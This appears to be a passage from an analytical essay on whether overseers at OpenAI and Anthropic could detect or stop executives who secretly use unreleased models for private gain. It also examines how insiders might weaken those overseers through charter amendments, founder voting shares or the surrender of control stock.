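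Employees may also have less influence over a future dispute. Tom Davidson and his co-authors worry that executives could use models to replace employees who refuse to help them. The same models could let a board keep a lab running after a mass resignation, if the board, rather than the executives, controlled access to them.

### What each overseer hears, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up more formal reporting since 2023, but none of the published terms gives an overseer a continuous view of who is using which model.

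| Overseer | Routine information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Safety practices in development and deployment; the chair also gets what the PBC's board gets | The chair can attend every PBC board and committee meeting |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Most members see the PBC's board papers, because they also sit on that board | PBC board meetings |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI's operations and its progress toward the mission | Quarterly with senior PBC staff, twice a year with Foundation directors |
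| Anthropic's trustees | Briefings, answers to their own requests, and advance notice of certain company actions | Briefings are "regular" |

The SSC chair has access to much the same information as the PBC's directors. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, this includes any additional information the directors get on AI safety. Executives who withheld information from the board would therefore be withholding it from the chair too. The committee could still ask its own questions, but it would need a reason to ask about private use.

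The attorney general's meetings have a similar weakness. OpenAI works with his office on the agenda and must give it timely information, but the "senior members" of the PBC who attend could include the executives misusing the model. The memorandum lets him hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. To investigate the use of a model, he would have to pay from his office's budget and rely on his general power to demand documents.

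In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trustees more rights to information by changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The company must now brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can also request an outside review of its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models, and they approve the company's choice of reviewers.

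A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect confidential customer information. If executives' own investment firm paid to license early access to a model, it would be a customer, and the company might refuse under this exception to tell the trustees what the firm was doing.

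Trustees must also be willing to ask awkward questions. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid confronting it, even if they own no shares.

### A model that stays inside the company

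Most published safeguards apply when a lab is about to release a model. Capability capture happens mainly before then, and an executive might never want to release the model.

The SSC's power to halt releases would not help if OpenAI never released the model. The committee's approval right is broader, because it covers the PBC's actions on safety and security in both development and deployment. There is a good case that this includes running a finished model internally. But the memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the recapitalization. If the committee had mainly reviewed launches until then, OpenAI could argue that the right covers only launches.

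An approval right works only when someone asks for approval, and executives hiding a private project would not ask. They could also say that the project was not an action by the PBC.

Anthropic's trustees receive advance notice of some model transfers. According to loops, the charter in force in early October required notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors could try to stop it. Executives who ran the model on Anthropic's own computers would not have to give notice, because they would not be transferring it. If they secretly copied it to their own firm's computers, Anthropic could hardly give notice of a transfer it didn't know about. The rule might also not cover licensed use if the firm used the model through Anthropic's systems and never received a copy.

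Even where notice is due, the trustees might have little time to respond. An earlier version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave them five calendar days for a different event, a transfer of stock with most of the votes.

#### Who decides first

At both labs, management makes the first decision about a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives that decision to Altman or a designated alternative, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene only afterward. If the chief executive were misusing the model, the committee would be relying on his account of it.

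Anthropic's policy is similar. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses similar dangers anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes another safeguard, an independent review of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, but says the bar for that review is very high.

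Neither safeguard depends on who is using the model. When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it said they would cover "all our deployed models", so their scope also depends on whether use inside the company counts as deployment. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. A decision about internal use seems even less likely to reach the directors.

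California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers internal use. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, by default every three months. But the law sets a high threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Using a model to trade stocks or plan an election campaign would not ordinarily qualify.

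#### Anthropic's plans for watching insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closer to addressing capability capture than any of these notice rights. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development once its models can do the work of all its researchers, or once AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In this "eyes on everything" state, as the company calls it, it would use AI to search these logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", human or AI.

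The policy also recommends that every leading developer show that even insiders with the most access could not use its models to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls strong enough to restrict the chief executive. But it says it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations on its own.

These plans have limits as a check on insiders. They cover catastrophic harm, so a private trading operation might not break any rule in the policy. Logs of AI development might also miss someone who only used a finished model. If an automated search did find something, the alert would presumably go to company staff, who would have to decide whether to tell a director or trustee about their own boss.

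In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard then protecting its most capable models, so that it no longer required defenses against sophisticated insiders. Some measures the company had planned in 2024 would still help, including a rule that more than one person must authorize access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). That rule makes a model harder to steal, but an executive who can already use the model through internal tools doesn't need to steal it.

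### Secret use, day by day

In the secret variant of the example, executives run an unreleased model for their own investment firm during the six months before its release. The timeline below assumes that nobody inside the lab reports them, that routine meetings are evenly spaced, that Anthropic briefs its trustees every quarter, and that the main safety review happens a month before release.

| Day | Event | What overseers would learn |
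|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends and the executives start using the model | Nothing about the private use |
| 45 | OpenAI's quarterly meeting with the attorney general, or Anthropic's briefing of its trustees | Perhaps that a new model exists |
| 90 | The attorney general's twice-yearly meeting with Foundation directors | Only what those directors know |
| 135 | The next quarterly meeting or briefing | Perhaps early test results and a planned release date |
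| 150 | Safety review before release | The SSC, or the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, learns what the model can do |
| 180 | Release | The public gets the model, and the executives lose their exclusive access |

By day 150, most overseers would probably know about the model, but none would have learned from these events that executives were using it for themselves. If OpenAI's chief executive, who sits on the Foundation's board, were involved, he would know from the start, but he would be the person the board needed to stop.

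After the release, overseers might find out by luck. The investment firm's profits could attract attention, the executives could fall out with one another, or a former employee could talk. A court might still make the executives give up their gains, but only after nobody had stopped them from making those gains.

Changing the dates would make little difference, because the overseers would still learn about the model's risks and not about who was using it. Even weekly meetings would probably miss the private use if the agenda stayed the same. A monthly list of everyone who had used an unreleased model, and for what purpose, would be far more useful if someone independent of the executives compiled it.

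### What could follow a report from inside

The assumption that nobody reports anything may be too pessimistic, because running a large model leaves records and an engineer might notice unexplained use in the first week. The SSC, the attorney general or the trustees could then hear about it months before the release.

Anthropic made reporting somewhat easier in March 2026, when it published an updated policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The updated policy offers more channels, protects against retaliation and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee who saw executives using a model to trade might not know whether the policy applied, and would do better to go directly to a director.

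At OpenAI, the SSC could respond to a report by treating the executives' access as a security risk and requiring the company to suspend it. This would test whether the committee's approval right covers internal use. If the PBC refused, the Foundation's board could replace PBC directors, but most of those directors also sit on the Foundation's board and would be voting on their own seats.

At Anthropic, the trustees would have to act through the directors, perhaps starting with those on the board's safety and risk committee.

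If the trustees knew and did nothing, few people could force them to act quickly. Sharma reports that the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its S-1, lets outside stockholders enforce it only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. The calculation leaves out the trust's share and the founders' special share. Someone who bought shares at the November 2026 listing could not qualify until November 2027. Amazon and Google each own more than 10 percent of the stock, but their Class N shares may not count because they have almost no votes.

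The agreement also gives separate enforcement rights to the company, the founders' company and the trustees. An outvoted trustee could apparently sue colleagues who ignored misconduct, much as a charity's director can in California. But the founders could also sue the trustees, alleging that they had exceeded their powers. Trustees unsure of their evidence might wait for more while the executives continued to use the model.

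Sharma suggests three tests of whether a lab could stop a launch: who has the authority to pause it, whether the company could afford the delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. He proposes that anyone who overrides a pause must record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". Private use of a model would need a similar rule, with the user's name and purpose recorded before access begins. That rule would cost a lab much less than a delayed launch, because stopping an executive's private project loses no sales.

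### Known interventions

Apart from the 2023 firing, the known interventions have mostly concerned releases and corporate structure. The attorneys general helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control, and the SSC has had model releases delayed. OpenAI's cooperation suggests that the SSC has influence when management is willing to listen, but it is weaker evidence that the SSC could influence an executive with a great deal to lose.

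Anthropic's trustees reportedly had a part in the limited release of Claude Mythos, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities. According to the founders, management also wanted to hold the model back, so the decision is not an example of trustees overruling executives.

When a lab holds back a model, sharing it with selected outside organizations gives some protection against capability capture, because insiders are no longer the only ones who can use it. Keeping it within the company would be safer against outside hackers but give insiders a greater advantage.

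### What outside auditors could add

Anthropic and OpenAI are among six companies that have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary.

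An auditor could find secret use without waiting for someone to report it. Financial auditors choose a sample of transactions and ask for the paperwork, rather than relying on a company's own list of suspicious payments. An AI auditor could do the same with an unreleased model by picking some of the largest uses of computing time and asking who approved them and why. In the example, such a check on day 30 could expose the investment firm five months before the release.

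Whether the new auditors do this will depend on their instructions. If the standards cover only a model's dangerous abilities, an auditor could approve all the safety tests without checking who was using the model. A yearly audit could also miss most of a six-month head start. Because the companies hire the auditors, it also matters whether auditors would report a problem first to the chief executive or to people outside management, such as the SSC or Anthropic's trustees.

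Anthropic may also go further than periodic audits. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the lab, even if its competitors do not. Because they would be there every day, they might hear of private use from engineers. They would need access to the usage records to confirm it, and the right to report what they found to someone who can remove an executive.

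## Whether insiders can change the rules

Overseers can act on a misuse only if they learn of it in time and still have their powers. Insiders who expected a confrontation might try to remove those powers first, by amending a charter, merging the company into another one or persuading the overseers to give up their shares. Each of these steps needs the consent of somebody besides the executives, nearly always the Foundation's board at OpenAI and usually the company's own board at Anthropic, where the trust fills most of the seats.

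Both labs have already changed their rules in ways that favored insiders. OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws made it harder for the PBC's board to dismiss the chief executive. In September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the co-founders collective control of most corporate votes, and the founders had that control by the time the company listed. Both changes made particular insiders harder to remove, though the overseers kept their power to choose directors.

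A change to Anthropic's charter also needs the board's approval, and in early October three of its six directors had been chosen by the trust. At least one of those three must have supported the founders' new share, unless Dario Amodei cast his tie-breaking vote despite his obvious interest in the outcome.

### Routes at OpenAI

The table combines the California Attorney General's memorandum with the general rules of Delaware company law.

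| Route | Who must agree | 21 days' notice to California? |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the Foundation's Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Probably, as a change of control |
| Change the mission in the PBC's charter | The PBC's board and stockholders, and the Foundation | Yes |
| Weaken the Class N rights in the charter | The PBC's board and stockholders, and the Foundation | Yes, if the loss is material |
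| Merge the PBC into another company | The PBC's board and stockholders, and the Foundation | Yes, if control changes |
| Sell the main models | The PBC's board and the Foundation, plus stockholders if little else would remain | Not on the list |
| Reduce the Safety and Security Committee's authority | The Foundation's board, plus the PBC for changes to their contract | No, only "advance notice" of material changes |
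| Move either headquarters out of California | The board concerned, with the Foundation's consent | Yes |

The most direct way to end the Foundation's powers over the PBC would be for the Foundation to give up its Class N stock. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, so no stockholder of the PBC has to agree. The Foundation keeps its vetoes and its right to appoint directors only as long as it holds the stock, so a single board vote could end them all. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, could vote against giving up the stock, but their nine colleagues could outvote them.

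The directors would still owe a duty to the mission, and an attorney general could sue them for breaching it. They would have no good defence if they had given the stock away, but a sale would be harder to judge. If investors offered $50 billion for the shares, the directors could argue that the money would do more for humanity than control of the PBC. The attorney general could cite *Holt*, in which the California Supreme Court reasoned that a charity must use its assets for their original purpose even if another use would also help the public.

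If the Foundation lost its Class N stock, ordinary stockholders would presumably choose the board, so the executives would not automatically be in charge. Those stockholders might be stricter than the Foundation about private use of the company's models. To secure their own position, executives would also need something like the special share that Anthropic's founders hold. The Foundation can now refuse to let the PBC create new shares that vote on directors, but it would lose that veto along with the Class N stock.

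#### Gaps in the charter protections

The attorneys general required OpenAI to write the charitable mission into the PBC's charter, according to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*. OpenAI's original plan included no such commitment. Changing the mission now requires the Foundation's approval and notice to California.

The mission-only rule for safety decisions is less clearly protected. Whether the Foundation can veto the rule's removal depends partly on which article of the charter contains it, and the list of changes that require 21 days' notice does not mention the rule.

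California could argue that OpenAI promised to keep the rule, because the memorandum says the PBC's charter "contains" it. OpenAI could answer that this described the charter on the day of the deal. The same dispute could arise over the Foundation's own mission, because the memorandum says it "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which does not clearly rule out a later change.

Bylaws are easier to change than the charter. A bylaw that protected the chief executive from dismissal would probably not need the Foundation's approval, because it would not formally change the Class N rights, even though it would make them less useful in practice.

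#### Selling the models or moving the company

Suppose executives proposed to sell OpenAI's main models to a new company that they and other employees owned. The Foundation would have to approve a sale of that size. But the notice rule covers a change of control, not a sale of assets, so California might hear about the plan only at its next quarterly meeting with the PBC. By then the new company could have copies of the models.

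Leaving California would achieve less, and OpenAI has more to gain from threatening to leave than from leaving. It agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' duties and their ability to advance the mission. If it left, the memorandum would remain in force, and the attorney general would keep his authority over the Foundation as long as the Foundation did business or held assets in California, which it almost certainly would.

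### What 21 days' notice allows

Suppose the Foundation tells California's attorney general on Monday, March 1, 2027, that it intends to consent to another company's takeover of the PBC. It could not consent until March 22. During those three weeks, the attorney general could demand further information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense, negotiate, or ask a court to block the deal.

The notice must include all the material facts. Under the memorandum, a notice that omits any of them counts as never filed, and the 21 days do not begin. This makes it risky for the Foundation to conceal an executive's personal interest in a deal, because the attorney general could later argue that the Foundation had consented without giving valid notice.

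The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so if he objected but did not sue, the Foundation could go ahead on March 22. To stop the Foundation, he would have to persuade a judge that the directors were breaching the memorandum or their legal duties. Three weeks is enough time to prepare a request for an emergency order but very little time to review a complicated transaction. Delaware's review of the recapitalization took a year, and the judge in Musk's case took about three months to rule on a preliminary injunction.

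It is also uncertain whether the rule covers a surrender of Class N stock. The rule applies before the Foundation consents to "a change of control of the PBC", and giving up the power to appoint every director looks like such a change. But the list does not mention a surrender, and the Foundation could argue that it was disposing of its own property, not consenting to a change of control. A court would probably find that reading strained, but the attorney general would have to learn of the surrender before he could contest it.

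California and the Foundation can also end the memorandum by written agreement. A future attorney general with different priorities could therefore release OpenAI from it without going to court.

### How a stock market listing would affect OpenAI

OpenAI said on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted paperwork for a public offering, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The company had not decided on the timing and warned that a listing might be "a while" away.

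Selling shares to the public would not by itself weaken the Foundation's control of the board. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of those outstanding, a 26 percent stake would fall to about 23.6 percent, but the Foundation's Class N stock would still let it appoint every director. Under the memorandum, the offering would also need the Foundation's approval if the new shares could vote on directors.

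The greater risk is that investors would demand changes before buying shares. Jesse Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure kept it from listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". OpenAI could argue to the attorneys general that a higher share price would give the Foundation more money for charity.

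Executives might ask for special voting shares at the same time, as Anthropic's founders did. Shares with half of the general vote would bring executives close to the two-thirds needed to remove up to a third of the directors in a year. If they reached two-thirds, they could remove the directors most likely to investigate them, but they could not choose the replacements. The Foundation could prevent this by refusing to approve the new shares.

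### Overriding or ending Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders cannot end the trust's board majority by adding seats. According to Anthropic's S-1, the trust's directors must hold a majority of all authorized seats, so if the board grew from seven to nine, the trust would elect at least five.

They would also struggle to amend the charter against the trustees' wishes. In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required a large stockholder majority and at least 75 percent of the board to approve any change to the clauses on the trust. On a board of seven, that would take six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. By October 2026, according to loops, converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. Delaware law also normally gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights,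 and the trust is the only holder of Class T.

Delaware courts have held that a merger can eliminate a class's rights without a separate vote of that class unless the charter's wording covers mergers. OpenAI's memorandum expressly includes changes "by way of merger or otherwise". At Anthropic, a merger would still need board approval, so if all seven seats were full, the founders would need the support of at least one of the trust's directors.

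#### The stockholder vote

Stockholders can also change the trust itself by a supermajority vote, which worried AI Lab Watch. Press reports have put the required majority at 85 percent. How much power this gives the founders depends on which votes count towards that majority.

If the founders' special share counts in the vote, nobody can end the trust without them, because the other stockholders together have only 49.9 percent. The founders could not end it alone either, because they would also need 34.9 of those 49.9 points, or about 70 percent of the ordinary Class A votes.

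The trust agreement leaves the founders' special share out when it determines which stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. If the 85 percent vote works the same way, the founders would have to rely on their ordinary shares. Some arithmetic shows how many votes those would carry:

- Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5 percent of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in total.
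- That fund, Amazon and Google together hold about a third of the stock, all of it in non-voting Class N shares. At most about 11 billion Class A shares are left.
- The seven founders own about 1.7 billion of those, or roughly 15 percent.

A measure that needs 85 percent of the vote fails if slightly more than 15 percent is withheld. The founders could therefore come close to blocking one even without their special share, but they would need almost every other voter to agree in order to end the trust.

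Through their Class F share, the founders vote on every director whom the trust does not elect. If the vote succeeded and the trust's stock disappeared with it, they would presumably choose all seven directors instead of three. The founders could then remove anyone investigating one of them.

Anthropic has planned for the trust losing its Class T stock. The S-1 describes the aim as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to Reuters' report for KSL. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That offers some protection against commercial pressure, but less against founders who say they are serving the mission.

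#### Founders and employees together

The employee vote on the trust's designated director can keep one director in place but cannot abolish the trust. Employees may also have a say in changing the rules, since Popular AI describes their Class E stock as voting on "specified protections". If this means the company needs employees' consent to weaken a protection, they are an extra check on the founders, but if their vote can replace the trust's consent, the founders could use it to bypass the trust. In either case, executives who wanted to change the rules would have a strong reason to campaign among staff whose careers they influence.

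### When the founders leave

The founders' special share does not last forever. It ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. Until then, its 50.1 percent of the vote stays the same as founders depart, so each remaining founder becomes more powerful. If decisions take a majority of the founders who remain, as Popular AI's account suggests, the numbers are as follows:

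| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct 50.1 percent of the vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | None, because the share ends |

Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, was concerned that as few as four people could control Anthropic's general vote, and that two could after enough founders left. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three founders, they could direct the share without anyone else's agreement.

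Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC, so his staying at the company would not keep the share in existence.

When the share ends, public stockholders will gain the deciding vote on three seats. The trust will keep its majority because Class T has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from that point. The directors' staggered terms would then begin, and under Delaware's default rule stockholders could remove a director mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct.

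Founders who wanted to stay in power would have to amend the charter before the share expired. They would need the board to propose the change, so the trust's directors could refuse and wait for the share to expire. The danger would be greatest if the trust had left a seat empty, as it had in October 2026, because the founders would then need to persuade fewer people.

### Leaving public benefit status

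A Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation by deleting the public benefit provisions from its charter. Until Delaware repealed the rule in July 2020, section 363 of the state's PBC law required approval from holders of two-thirds of the voting stock. The change now follows the usual procedure for amending a charter, in which the board adopts a resolution recommending the amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. A PBC can also convert by merging into an ordinary corporation. The easier exit makes becoming a PBC less risky for a company, but it also makes the commitment less binding.

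At OpenAI, stockholders other than the Foundation could probably form a majority to end the company's public benefit status. They would still need the Foundation's written approval, because the change would delete the article that states the mission. California would also get 21 days' notice.

At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough to approve a charter amendment in a stockholder vote under Delaware's default rule. But the board must propose the amendment first, and with seven directors in office, the founders' three seats would leave them one vote short of a majority.

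The trust would therefore have a veto through its directors, as long as they voted together. The trustees could try to replace a director who planned to vote for the exit, though they might fail to remove the designated director. Delaware also lets a charter require a larger vote or the consent of a particular class of stock. Such a clause covering the public benefit provisions would give the trustees their own veto, which would be more secure because it would not depend on how individual directors voted.

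#### xAI's quiet exit

A company can drop its benefit corporation status without attracting much attention, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did. It was set up in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form, and had dropped that status by May 2024. About three months later, Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their mission. The change at xAI became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it.

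Anthropic could not give up its public benefit status as quietly as xAI did, because a listed company would have to describe the proposal in a public filing before the change took effect. OpenAI is still private, and its notice to California need not be public, so its customers and employees might learn of such a change only afterward. The state's attorney general would still know, whereas no one outside xAI could count on being told.

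Giving up PBC status might not help insiders much. Directors and officers of an ordinary corporation owe the same duty of loyalty, so secretly using a model for a private investment firm would still breach it. Executives who use a model for political ends might even prefer to stay in a PBC, where they can say that their project serves humanity, because in an ordinary corporation they would have to explain how it benefited the stockholders. Insiders would mainly gain freedom from directors and stockholders who might invoke the public benefit against them.

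### Why trustees need a check too

Morley and colleagues defend the stockholders' power over the trust as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. If the trustees became reckless, or used their board seats to help a political ally get access to Anthropic's models, somebody would need a way to stop them, and a lawsuit could take years. Anthropic's structure is also new, so people need a way to amend the trust if its designers made mistakes.

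This is a good argument for having an override, but it doesn't show who should hold it. When the trust's lawyers made this argument in 2023, the founders had no special votes, and a stockholder supermajority would have consisted mostly of outside investors. Depending on how the votes count, the founders may now be able to block the failsafe's use against trustees who protect them. They would also be well placed to lead a campaign to use it against other trustees.

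Anthropic could borrow the vote of disinterested stockholders that Delaware uses for deals with insiders, and exclude the founders and any employees under investigation from a vote on ending the trust. Investors could still remove trustees who had gone badly wrong, but an executive could not help remove trustees who were investigating him. If adopting the rule required a charter amendment, however, the founders could use their 50.1 percent to vote it down.
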